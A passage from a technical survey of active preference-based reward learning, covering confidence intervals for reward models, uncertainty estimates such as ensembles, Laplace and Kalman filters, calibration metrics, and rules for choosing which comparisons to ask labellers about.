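where $K_t$ holds the similarities among the comparisons already answered, $k_t(q)$ holds their similarities to $q$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation. The width shrinks as labellers answer similar comparisons. For the logistic function the multiplier is

$$\beta_t = B + \tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\big(\gamma_t+\log\tfrac1\delta\big)}.$$

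The information gain $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ answers can reveal about a function of this kind, and it replaces the number of features. $B$ limits a norm of the reward function that grows with both the function's size and its roughness, so $B$ is harder to judge than a plain limit on rewards.

The coverage guarantee still holds when linear rewards are replaced with kernels, but the guarantee that intervals narrow may not. For the Matérn kernel, a common choice, $\gamma_t$ grows like $t^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $\nu$ describes how smooth the reward is. The theorem bounds the typical interval width by a term of order $\gamma_t/\sqrt t$, which shrinks only if $d<2\nu$. Pásztor and colleagues describe the resulting regret bound as sublinear without stating this condition. With $\nu=2.5$, the condition holds for their two-dimensional test functions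 but would fail for the 32-dimensional text embeddings in their restaurant experiment. Their method still had the lowest regret in that experiment, which used answers simulated from users' ratings.

In the tests against a fixed reference, they also set the multiplier to 1 instead of using the proven value, and tuned $B$ and $\lambda$ by trial. The formula gives at least 2.1 for every combination they tried.

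### General function classes and the eluder dimension

The log-loss set requires neither linearity nor a kernel. Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure the uncertainty about a comparison by the largest difference between the reward gaps that any two functions in the set assign to it. The set contains the true reward function if the function class does. But this does not guarantee that answers to some comparisons reduce the uncertainty about others. The eluder dimension measures whether they do. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, at every step, some function in the class agrees with the true function on all the earlier comparisons but clearly differs from it on the next.

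For example, consider 1,000 responses and a reference response whose reward is 0. The class contains one function that gives every response a reward of 0, and 1,000 functions that each give a reward of 1 to a single response and 0 to the rest. Suppose the all-zero function is true. Comparing the first 500 responses with the reference then cannot show whether the 501st has a reward of 1. The eluder dimension is at least 1,000, even though the elementary radius is only $\log(1{,}001/0.05)\approx9.9$. Excluding the function that gives a particular response a reward of 1 takes about 82 comparisons of that response with the reference, so excluding all the wrong functions in this way takes about 82,000.

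Suppose instead that every function in the class multiplies one known feature by an unknown weight. Comparing any two responses that differ in the feature gives evidence about the same weight, so the eluder dimension is small no matter how many responses there are. With $d$ features, it is of order $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a version of the eluder dimension that weights disagreements by the slope of the logistic function. This keeps $\kappa$ out of the main term of their regret bound, which for linear rewards is of order $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$ after $T$ rounds. The second term doesn't grow with $T$, but with $S=5$ and ten features it is about 22 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. Regret in a single round is at most 10 units of reward, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first two million rounds.

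Computation is also a problem for neural networks. Finding the largest disagreement would mean searching through all settings of the weights that fit the answers nearly as well as the best. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for general classes to future work, and they calculate the eluder dimension only for linear and kernel classes.

### Very wide networks

Another way to get a theorem is to make the network so wide that training barely moves any single weight. The network's output is then almost a linear function of the changes in its weights. The features are the gradients $g(x;\theta_0)$ of the output with respect to the weights, taken at the random starting point $\theta_0$. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use this idea to choose comparisons. For a network $h$ of width $w$, their interval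 for the reward gap between two responses is

$$h(a)-h(b) \;\pm\; \big(\nu_T\, s_T(a,b) + 2\varepsilon_w\big).$$

The width $s_T$ is like that of the linear ellipsoid, with gradient differences as the features. In this report's convention for $\kappa$, the multiplier is

$$\nu_T = \sqrt{\tfrac{\kappa}{\lambda}}\sqrt{\tilde d+2\log\tfrac1\delta} + B + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\kappa}},$$

where $\tilde d$ is an effective number of dimensions. The extra term $\varepsilon_w$ accounts for the fact that a finite network isn't exactly linear, and it is proportional to $w^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log w}\,(T/\lambda)^{4/3}$.

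This last term makes the interval useless at realistic network widths. With $\lambda=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error below one unit of reward after 100 answers requires a width of about $10^{16}$. Verma and colleagues used a width of 50 in their experiments, where the same expression is in the hundreds. They also fixed the multiplier at 1.0, although the formula gives at least 4.9 with their settings for any reward function. The theorem can't explain why their method often did better than the alternatives on synthetic rewards with simulated labellers.

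The theory applies even less well to a fine-tuned language model. It assumes that the features stay fixed at their random initialization, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and is useful partly because it changes the features.

### Estimates used in practice

With large reward models, researchers typically compute a reward $r$ and a measure of spread $u$, and use the interval

$$r(x,y) \pm \beta\,u(x,y).$$

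The methods differ in where the spread comes from.

**Ensembles of small heads.** An ensemble trains $K$ small networks on the same frozen features from different random starting weights. The reward is their average and $u$ is their standard deviation,

$$u = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-r)^2}.$$

The heads should agree where the data determine the reward, but elsewhere their different starting weights can lead to different predictions. Because the heads share one set of features, none of them can detect a difference that those features miss. Each head would therefore give the two proofs above the same reward.

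Heads can also differ by an additive constant, which raises the standard deviation of their rewards even when they agree on the gap between responses. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. Both heads put the gap at 1, yet the standard deviation across heads is about 3.5 for each response. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero. A second penalty keeps each head close to its own starting weights so that the ensemble stays diverse.

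**Ensembles of low-rank adapters.** A low-rank adapter is a small trainable addition to a network's weight matrices. Training several adapters gives several versions of the whole language model using a fraction of the usual compute. The formula for $u$ stays the same. The ensemble members can now learn different features, but they may make similar mistakes because they start from the same pretrained model.

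**Dropout** randomly switches off some of a network's internal values. *RewardUQ* applies it to a language model trained by direct preference optimization. This method defines a response's reward through the ratio of the model's probabilities for it before and after training. The program computes each response's reward under 20 random dropout patterns and uses the standard deviation as the uncertainty estimate. The standard deviation depends partly on the dropout rate, which the experimenters choose, and it need not shrink towards zero as answers accumulate.

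**The Laplace approximation.** This method fits one linear layer and approximates the plausible weights by a normal distribution around the fit. The spread is

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x,y)},$$

with the same information matrix $H$ as in the ellipsoid. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows Das and colleagues' practical version and leaves out the slopes $\sigma'$ that weight each answer. These slopes are at most 0.25, so the shortcut counts every answer as at least four times as informative as it is. Where data dominate the regularisation, the stated standard deviation is at most half of what it should be.

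**The Kalman filter.** Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid retraining after each answer. They restrict a small network's weights to a 200-dimensional subspace and keep a normal distribution over positions in it, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $p$ be the predicted probability for a comparison and $g$ the gradient of its reward gap. After an answer $y$, the filter first adds a little noise $U$ to $\Sigma$ and then updates

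$$G=\Sigma J^\top(J\Sigma J^\top+V)^{-1},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+G(y-p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-GJ\Sigma,$$

with $J=p(1-p)\,g^\top$. The reward gap then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}$, though in practice they draw 100 networks from the distribution and compare their predictions.

The filter assumes the same noise variance, $V = 0.07$, for every comparison. When both options are equally likely to be chosen, the actual variance of the answer is 0.25, so the filter treats such answers as more than three times as informative as they are. Zhou and Biyik chose $V$, $U$ and the initial covariance by trial and found that performance was sensitive to all three.

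| Estimate | Source of the spread | Multiplier used |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (Pásztor and colleagues, fixed reference) | similarity to answered comparisons | 1, where the theorem gives at least 2.1 |
| Wide network (Verma and colleagues) | gradients at the random start | 1.0, where the theorem gives at least 4.9 |
| 20 small heads (*RewardUQ*) | disagreement between heads | 2 |
| 8 low-rank adapters (*RewardUQ*) | disagreement between adapters | not reported |
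| Dropout, 20 patterns (*RewardUQ*) | disagreement between patterns | 2 |
| Laplace approximation (*RewardUQ*) | curvature around the fit | 0.5 |
| Kalman filter (Zhou and Biyik) | covariance in the subspace | none, but three noise settings fix the width |

None of the reported multipliers comes from a coverage calculation. If the normal approximation behind the Laplace method were exact, an interval of half a standard deviation on either side of the estimate would contain the true reward only 38% of the time, before accounting for any error from the shortcut with the slopes.

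Conformal prediction uses data to set the width of its intervals, making them just wide enough to contain, say, 90% of the recorded scores in a calibration set. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) includes several conformal methods among its baselines and sets aside 20% of the training data for calibration. Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage of new scores from the same source, on average over cases. The guarantee doesn't extend to the unobserved true reward. It also assumes that old and new cases are interchangeable, which no longer holds when a learner chooses its own comparisons.

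Zhou and Biyik tested their filter mainly on simulated robots and mazes, with simulated labellers and 60 chosen comparisons per task. It predicted held-out answers at least as well as four other methods and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. In a test on one task with three random seeds, its predicted probabilities were the best calibrated by one of two measures. When the labels came from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between people's preferences. They don't know whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

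### How the methods compare on language models

*RewardUQ* compares dropout, the Laplace approximation and the two kinds of ensemble on language models. It starts from generic Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the experiments with them stop at 4 billion parameters. The training sets are UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs, labelled by a language model), a Skywork set of 77,000 pairs and a Tulu 3 set of 273,000. All the final tests use RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

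The study measures the calibration of predicted probabilities by sorting predictions into bins $B_m$ and comparing the average prediction $\hat p(B_m)$ with the observed frequency $P(B_m)$:

$$\text{prediction error}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|P(B_m)-\hat p(B_m)\big|.$$

For bounds, it first converts reward intervals into win probabilities. The upper bound for $y$ beating $y'$ uses the top of $y$'s interval and the bottom of $y'$'s. The program then bins these upper bounds and counts only the cases where the average bound $\bar p(B_m)$ is too low:

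$$\text{bound error}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(P(B_m)-\bar p(B_m),\,0\big).$$

Lower bounds give the same number, because every pair enters the calculation in both orders.

For the 0.6 and 4 billion parameter Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, every method had a prediction error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across all the experiments, prediction error was typically below 0.1 and bound error below 0.04, but bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest generic model. The errors are low partly because the experimenters had discarded settings whose errors on UltraFeedback exceeded 0.05 for predictions or 0.01 for bounds.

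The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that use frozen features did worse than adapters and dropout with generic models, but improved greatly with Skywork models. This is evidence that the frozen-feature assumption is a problem in practice as well as in theory. But the better features were learned from about 400 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback contains, and the resulting intervals leave out any uncertainty that remains in the features.

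The ranking score also makes it hard to separate good uncertainty estimates from accurate predictions. It calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Let $C_+$ and $C_-$ be the shares of all pairs with confident correct and confident wrong predictions, and $a$ the overall accuracy. The score is

$$\frac{C_+}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{C_-}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

A model with zero-width intervals, which provide no uncertainty estimate, scores 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.62 at 90%. Some of the benefit of a better starting model therefore comes from higher accuracy, which *RewardUQ* also reports separately.

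### What a low calibration error leaves open

The bound error only measures whether bounds are too tight, so a model that gave every win probability an interval from 0 to 1 would have a bound error of zero. *RewardUQ* also combines intervals in a way that tends to make them wide. If two responses have the same estimated reward and each interval extends one unit either way, the gap between their rewards can be anywhere from $-2$ to 2, and the win probability can be anywhere from 12% to 88%. With the same two intervals, the range would be this wide even if all the members of an ensemble agreed about the gap, because the calculation uses each response's spread separately.

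Accurate predictions can also produce a low bound error, even when the intervals have zero width. The bound error is then exactly half the prediction error, so a model with a prediction error below 0.02 would have a bound error below 0.01. One can therefore infer little about the intervals from a low bound error without knowing how wide they are.

Narrow intervals can have no calibration error and still never contain the true probability. Suppose labellers prefer the first response 95% of the time in half of the comparisons and 45% of the time in the other half. A model that can't tell the two halves apart predicts 70% for every comparison, with bounds of 65% and 75%. The observed frequency is also 70%, so both calibration errors are zero, but no interval contains the true probability. Binned frequencies test averages over many comparisons, so they don't establish whether the intervals cover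 the true reward function, which nobody observes.

Calibration can also fail on new kinds of response. If a reward model predicts 95% where the truth is 50%, but only on 1% of the test pairs, this adds at most 0.0045 to the prediction error. A language model trained to get high rewards may produce mostly responses of that kind. *RewardUQ* tests its reward models on a different dataset from the ones it trains them on, which is harder than using held-out pairs from the same source. But it doesn't train language models against them, so its calibration figures don't cover the responses that such training would produce.

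## Choosing the next comparison

Suppose the budget allows one more comparison involving responses A, B and C, which labellers have so far compared only with a reference. B has the widest confidence interval, A may or may not beat the reference, and C is B's closest rival for first place. Which response to ask about next depends on what the reward model is for, and selection rules differ mainly in the purpose they serve.

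### The widest interval

Das and colleagues pick the prompt and the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain:

$$(x_t,y_t,y'_t)=\arg\max_{x,\,y,\,y'}\sqrt{z^\top H_t(\hat\theta_t)^{-1}z},\qquad z=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y').$$

The goal is a small suboptimality gap on the worst prompt. The final policy picks the response with the highest reward under the average of all the estimates made along the way. For any prompt, the loss is at most the half-width of the interval for the comparison between the best response and the one the policy picks, averaged over all rounds. The selection rule could have picked this comparison in any round and always picked one whose interval was at least as wide, so the loss is at most the average half-width of the comparisons that labellers answered.

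These widths can't all stay large, because each answer narrows the intervals in its own direction. The squares of the $T$ square roots above add up to at most about $2\kappa d\log(1+T/\lambda\kappa d)$, so the average square root is at most of order $\sqrt{\kappa d/T}$, up to logarithms. Multiplying the square roots by $\rho_t$, which grows like $\sqrt d$, gives the half-widths, so the guarantee is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, up to logarithms and powers of $S$.

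In the example, the rule picks B. If B keeps winning 90% of its comparisons, each answer adds only 0.09 to its information, so the rule will pick B about 74 more times before C's interval becomes the widest. B already beats the reference according to the approximate intervals, so these answers mostly measure the size of its lead.

### Planning all the questions in advance

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, choose every comparison before the first answer arrives. Let $\pi(z)$ be the share of the budget that goes to comparison $z$, and let

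$$V_\pi=\sum_z\pi(z)\,zz^\top.$$

A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $z^\top V_\pi^{-1}z$, and so the width of the widest interval. A D-optimal design maximises $\log\det V_\pi$, and so minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same design achieves both, and Mukherjee and colleagues extend this result to questions that offer more than two responses. Under this design, the largest value of $z^\top V_\pi^{-1}z$ equals $d$, the number of features. In the running example, $d=3$ and each response gets a third of the answers.

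The solution never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different comparisons, which is 55 for ten features but about 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. When people give numerical scores, the largest squared prediction error falls like $d^2/n$ after $n$ questions, and a similar result holds when they rank responses. For numerical scores, the probability of misordering two responses with gap $\Delta$ is at most $2\exp(-\Delta^2n/4d)$. With ten features and a gap of 0.1, this bound falls to 5% after about 15,000 questions.

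A fixed design makes the statistics simpler because the questions don't depend on the answers, but it can't drop questions that early answers have settled. It also leaves out the slopes $\sigma'$, which depend on the unknown rewards.

There is an adaptive version that picks one comparison at a time to increase the determinant as much as possible. For the information matrix, with the estimate held fixed,

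$$\det(H+\sigma'zz^\top)=\det(H)\,\big(1+\sigma'\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big),$$

so this version maximises the squared width multiplied by the slope. Without the slopes it is identical to the widest-interval rule. With them, it discounts comparisons whose answers are predictable. In the running example it also picks B, but only until B has as many answers as A and C, which takes 30 more answers instead of 74.

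### When random prompts fail

Many developers pick prompts at random. Das and colleagues use an example with $N$ prompts and two responses to each to prove that this can leave a learner with a large loss. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is $z_g=(1,0)$ on all but one prompt, and $z_b=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on the remaining one. The true parameter is $\theta^*=\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the reward gap is $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

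The proof has three steps:

1. A learner who draws $T$ prompts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, misses the rare prompt with probability $(1-1/N)^T$.
2. Setting $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$ makes each answer correct with probability $1-1/N$. Given that the learner missed the rare prompt, all $T$ answers are correct with probability $(1-1/N)^T$.
3. If both things happen, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the parameter's length allows. The estimate is $(\alpha,0)$, which predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ on the rare prompt and so picks the worse response there.

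Both happen with probability at least $1-2T/N$. With $N=10{,}000$ prompts and $T=100$ answers, this bound is 98%, and the loss on the rare prompt is $\log 9{,}999\approx9.2$.

The loss is this large because it is measured only at the worst prompt. The learner is right about the other 9,999, so the average loss is $\log(N-1)/N$, or about 0.0009. Someone who cares about the average user can ignore a loss of this size, but it would matter if the rare prompt stood for something like a medical emergency.

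The example also doesn't show that active selection has a better guarantee. The assumptions allow gaps as large as $\alpha$, so $\kappa$ is about $e^\alpha\approx N^2$, or 100 million here. With two features, and leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of $S$, the upper bound $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ is about 2,000 after 100 answers, although no policy can lose more than 9.2. The bound only drops below 9.2 after about 4.7 million answers, and by then a random learner would have seen the rare prompt hundreds of times.

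Active selection works well on this example, although this doesn't follow from the theorem. After one answer about an ordinary prompt, the rare prompt has the widest interval, so the rule picks it next. If both answers are correct, the maximum likelihood estimate is exactly $\theta^*$, because the two directions are symmetric about it.

A small change to the example gives the separation that the theorem was meant to show. If the directions stay the same but the gap is 3 on every prompt, then $\alpha=6$ and $\kappa$ is about 400, however many prompts there are. Answers about ordinary prompts put the first weight near 3 but carry no information about the second. If the fitting program favors small weights, it sets the second to 0 and predicts a gap of about $-1.5$ on the rare prompt, which again has the wrong sign. Since $\kappa$ no longer grows with $N$, one can make $T$ large enough for the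 active bound to fall below 3, and then make $N$ so much larger that a random learner would probably miss the rare prompt, although the average loss would still be tiny.

Mukherjee and colleagues give a milder example, in which only one of $L$ questions provides information about a feature. Random sampling still learns in this case, but its squared error falls like $dL/n$ instead of $d^2/n$. With three features and 10,000 questions, $dL/n$ is over 3,000 times $d^2/n$. In all of these examples, random sampling does badly because something important for at least one prompt appears in very few of the others. If the features of most prompts overlap heavily, choosing the comparisons has much less advantage over sampling them at random.

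### Information gain

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and can pick the comparison whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. The expected reduction is

$$I(q)=h\big(\mathbb{E}_r[p_r(q)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[h(p_r(q))\big],\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $p_r(q)$ is the probability that the first response wins comparison $q$ if $r$ is the true reward function. This is the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the answer, measured by the entropy $h$ instead of the variance. If two equally plausible functions predict 95% and 5%, the gain is 0.49 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a known tie it is zero.

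In the running example, the gain from one more answer is roughly $1/(2n)$ for a response with $n$ answers, regardless of its win share, so the rule picks B.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that this treats all uncertainty about the parameters as equally important. Some parameters affect only a few responses, and many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. They therefore let the user supply a function $f(r,r')$ that measures how well two reward functions agree on whatever matters. The rule then picks the comparison that maximises the expected agreement after the answer:

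$$\arg\max_q\sum_{y}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\big[P(y\mid q,r)\,P(y\mid q,r')\,f(r,r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(y\mid q,r)\big]}.$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $y$, and $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the current distribution. A program can compute this without refitting anything for each possible answer. Plain information gain is the special case where $f$ is the log-probability of $r$ after the answer.

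Suppose, for example, that $f$ is 1 when two functions agree about which of A, B and C beat the reference, and 0 otherwise. The rule then picks A, because it is already almost certain that B and C beat the reference. Ellis and colleagues prove that picking greedily is close to optimal if expected agreement never falls as answers arrive and shows diminishing returns. Whether these conditions hold depends on $f$, so they have to be checked for each new $f$.

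### Asking only where the sign is open

Zhao and Jun want to know which response is better in every comparison. For this purpose, an interval from 0.1 to 4 is finished and an interval from $-0.4$ to 0.8 is not, although the first is much wider. They define the remaining uncertainty of a comparison as the distance its interval would have to shrink before it no longer contains zero:

$$\min\{-\text{lower end},\ \text{upper end}\}=D(z)-|\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

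where $D(z)$ is the half-width. Their greedy algorithm always picks the comparison with the largest value. A negative value means that the sign is settled.

| Score for the next question | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (widest interval) | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.37 | B |
| Increase in log-determinant (D-optimal) | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.025 | B |
| Information gain, in nats | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.012 | B |
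| Remaining uncertainty, approximate intervals | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.38 | A |
| Remaining uncertainty, intervals valid at all times | 0.77 | 0.18 | −0.05 | A |

The information gains assume that every win probability was equally likely at the start. The intervals that hold at all times leave B's sign undetermined, but more uncertainty remains about A, so the choice is the same.

Zhao and Jun show how much this can matter using a case with $d$ comparisons, each with its own parameter. The reward gap is 1 in all but one of them, which is a near-tie with a small gap $\varepsilon$. Settling the sign of a gap $g$ takes a number of answers proportional to $1/g^2$. The widest-interval rule spreads questions almost evenly, so the near-tie gets its $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers only once every other comparison has about as many, for a total of order $d/\varepsilon^2$. The remaining-uncertainty rule drops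 each comparison as soon as its sign is settled, so its total is only of order $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the totals are 10,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The constants are large, so with the intervals used in the proof and $\delta=0.05$, the totals are about 9.7 million and 173,000. Their ratio is still around 50, consistent with the formulas. The proof assumes these intervals are valid even though the algorithm chooses its questions adaptively. This is easy to fix here because each comparison has its own parameter, and using intervals that hold at all times would change only the logarithms.

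The widest-interval rule needs more answers here because it keeps selecting comparisons that are already settled. If it dropped them, using the same intervals, it would also need only about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ answers. Das and colleagues include such a step in their version for general function classes, which discards a response once another is clearly better and drops a prompt once only one response is left.

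Which rule is better also depends on the goal. Getting the near-tie wrong lowers the reward by only 0.1. If the learner would accept that loss, it can leave the near-tie unsettled, and then both rules need only about $d$ answers. In the running example, if A's win share stays at 55%, it would take about 345 more answers for A's approximate interval to exclude zero. That would settle whether A is slightly better than the reference, but B and C are probably better than both. People may also be less reliable on near-ties than the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

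### How few answers could be enough

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for every method that, whatever the true rewards, gets all the signs right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Such a method must collect enough answers to rule out every reward function that reverses a sign. How quickly it can do this depends on how much each answer lowers a wrong candidate's log-likelihood on average, which also determines how quickly a confidence set excludes that candidate.

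For a single comparison with a gap of 0.1, the hardest alternative to rule out is a tie. Each answer lowers the tie's log-likelihood by about 0.00125 on average, relative to the truth. The lower bound is $\log(1/2.4\delta)$ divided by this number, or about 1,700 answers at $\delta=0.05$. For the case with 100 comparisons, the bound is about 3,600 answers. The greedy total of 173,000 is almost 50 times as large, so it may be possible to improve the intervals, the proof or both by a lot.

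Their other algorithm comes with a guarantee that adapts to the problem. It divides the budget to minimise

$$\max_z\frac{z^\top H(\pi,\theta^*)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2},$$

where $H(\pi,\theta^*)$ is $V_\pi$ with each term weighted by its slope. This is like a G-optimal design, except that dividing by the squared gap moves questions towards near-ties. Since $\theta^*$ is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds, using each round's estimate to plan the next one and removing comparisons whose signs are settled. The main term in its number of answers is within a factor of $\kappa/8$ of the lower bound, apart from logarithms. If gaps are at most 3, this factor is 2.8. At 6 it is 51, and at 10 it is about 2,750.

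Before the first round, though, the algorithm needs a rough estimate. This warm-up takes a number of answers inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the answer model, and the user has to know a lower bound on that slope. For ten features, a pool of 1,000 comparisons, gaps of at most 3 and $\delta=0.05$, the warm-up requires more than 17 million answers, or over 17,000 per comparison. This makes the method impractical as written, but it is still useful for understanding the problem. The greedy algorithm has no warm-up and doesn't need the slope, but it has no comparable guarantee outside the special case above.

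### Looking for the best response

Ranking every pair is unnecessary if the system only has to give good responses. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, first look for a prompt on which the value of the best response is uncertain:

$$x_t=\arg\max_x\Big(\max_y U_t(x,y)-\max_y L_t(x,y)\Big).$$

Here $U_t$ and $L_t$ are upper and lower confidence bounds on a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen response to the same prompt. The algorithm then compares the response that has the highest upper bound against a random response.

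The same formula, applied to the reward gaps in the running example, gives $4.26-0.38=3.88$, which is the top of B's approximate interval minus the bottom of C's. A contributes nothing because its upper end is only 0.82. Unlike remaining uncertainty, this score doesn't rise when two poor responses are close together.

The suboptimality gap on the worst prompt falls like $1/\sqrt T$ multiplied by a measure of how much answers can reveal. The proof assumes that the reward and the chance of beating a random response are smooth in the same sense. Das and colleagues object that this assumption generally fails under the Bradley-Terry model. They also think comparing against random responses wastes questions, because a labeller will almost always prefer the other response. Mehta and colleagues recognise this second problem for language models, where a random string of tokens is obviously bad, and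 use a different method for them.

Another approach, which Ellis and colleagues credit to Wilde and colleagues, is to find two plausible reward functions for which acting on either one would give much worse results if the other were correct. Labellers then compare the best response under each. In the running example, this means comparing B with C, a pair that labellers have never compared directly. The method requires finding the best behaviour for any given reward function, which is easy with a short list of responses but hard for a robot that must plan a whole movement.

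### Counting the cost of the questions

If the labellers are also the users, bad responses have a cost while the system is still learning. Ben Yahmed and colleagues pick both responses together to limit regret:

$$(y_t,y'_t)=\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \hat f_t(y)+\hat f_t(y')+\omega_t(y,y').$$

The first two terms favour responses with high estimated rewards. The last term, $\omega_t$, is the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the pair's reward gap. For an ordinary interval, this is the interval's full width. With approximate 95% intervals, B against C scores $2.20+1.10+4.37=7.67$, ahead of B against A at 6.71 and B against the reference at 6.33. B against itself scores 4.40, because the gap between a response and itself is known to be zero.

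The proof compares the chosen pair with two others the rule could have picked, each made up of the best response, $y^*$, and one of the chosen responses. Neither pair scored higher than the chosen one, and adding the two resulting inequalities shows that the average regret of the chosen responses is at most $\omega_t(y_t,y'_t)$. A comparison with high regret must therefore also be uncertain, and the eluder dimension limits how often uncertain comparisons can occur. For linear rewards, Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that no method can improve on the $d\sqrt T$ in the main term of the regret bound, so only the logarithmic factors and the second term, $\kappa d^3$, are left to improve.

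Pásztor and colleagues treat the choice as a game between a leader and a follower. For each possible first response, the follower picks the opponent against which its lower confidence bound is worst. The leader picks the first response for which this worst case is best:

$$y_t=\arg\max_y\ \min_{y'}\ \mathrm{LCB}_t(y,y').$$

The method compares only responses that could still be the best. In the running example, the leader is B and the follower is C, since the approximate interval for B's lead over C goes down to $-1.09$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that the regret bound for this method grows like $\kappa^2\gamma_T\sqrt T$, where $\gamma_T$ is the information gain of the kernel.

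Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of confidence bounds. A program draws two reward functions from the current distribution and compares the best response under the first with the best under the second, so likely winners appear often and uncertain ones occasionally. Li and colleagues prove regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ for a version of this method. It needs no search over a confidence set, but some of its comparisons can be uninformative. In the running example, with normal distributions around the estimates, B is the best response under both draws about 70% of the time, and comparing B with itself teaches the learner nothing. If the aim is to collect informative answers, the program can redraw until the two responses differ.

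### Deciding whether to ask at all

Users' prompts often arrive one at a time, and the learner can only decide whether each one is worth a label. Ji and colleagues pair a random response with the one that has the highest optimistic reward. They ask a labeller only if

$$\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}z}>\Gamma,$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the information matrix without the slopes. To see why skipping is safe, let $\beta$ be the multiplier that turns the square root into a half-width. When the width is below the threshold, the optimistic response can be at most $2\beta\Gamma$ worse than the best one. Choose $\Gamma$ so that $2\beta\Gamma$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the smallest nonzero loss that any response can have. The loss must then be zero.

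Each question has a width above $\Gamma$, and widths shrink as answers accumulate, so the number of questions is at most of order $d/\Gamma^2$, up to a logarithm. Ji and colleagues treat $\kappa$ as a constant and state the result as $d^2/\Delta^2$ questions and regret of $d^2/\Delta$, however many prompts arrive. But $\beta$ is proportional to $\kappa$, so the bound on the number of questions grows like $\kappa^2d^2/\Delta^2$. With ten features, $\Delta=0.5$ and gaps of at most 3, this is about 200,000 questions, leaving out numerical constants and logarithms.

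For language models, the paper replaces the width with the size of the estimated reward gap. As printed, the formula calls for a label when this gap is large, but the paper's explanation and reported counts imply that a label is requested when the gap is small. The number of questions rises from 16,000 to 43,000 when the threshold goes from 1.0 to 1.8. When the program doesn't request a label, it trains on its own predicted answer. According to the paper, its theory doesn't cover this version. This version also can't distinguish a comparison that nobody has answered from a known tie, so it would keep requesting labels for both.

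Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, give an algorithm that works without knowing $\Delta$. For each prompt, the learner lists every response that is the best under some function in the confidence set. If the list has only one entry, the learner uses that response without asking for a comparison. Otherwise it picks two from the list to compare, at first uniformly at random. Once the accumulated uncertainty passes a limit, it favours responses with higher estimated rewards. The learner asks for at most on the order of $\min\{T,d^2/\Delta^2\}$ comparisons, where $d$ is now the eluder dimension and $\Delta$ the smallest margin by which a best response beats another.

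This bound omits a factor that Ji and colleagues give as the cube of the number of responses. With 30 candidate responses per prompt, that factor is 27,000. Neither guarantee is better in general, because one requires a number that nobody knows in advance and the other becomes weak when there are many candidates.

In the running example, the approximate intervals rule out only the reference as the best response, so the method of Sekhari and colleagues would still request a comparison. A threshold of 0.5 on the standard error would allow questions about B but not about A or C.

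### When to stop

A natural time to stop collecting comparisons is when the confidence intervals are precise enough for the reward model's intended use. To rank every pair, Zhao and Jun stop once $D(z)<|\hat\theta^\top z|$ for all comparisons. If two responses were exactly tied, this rule would never stop, but their theory assumes there are no ties. A practical version needs a tolerance, such as treating two responses as equal once the whole interval lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

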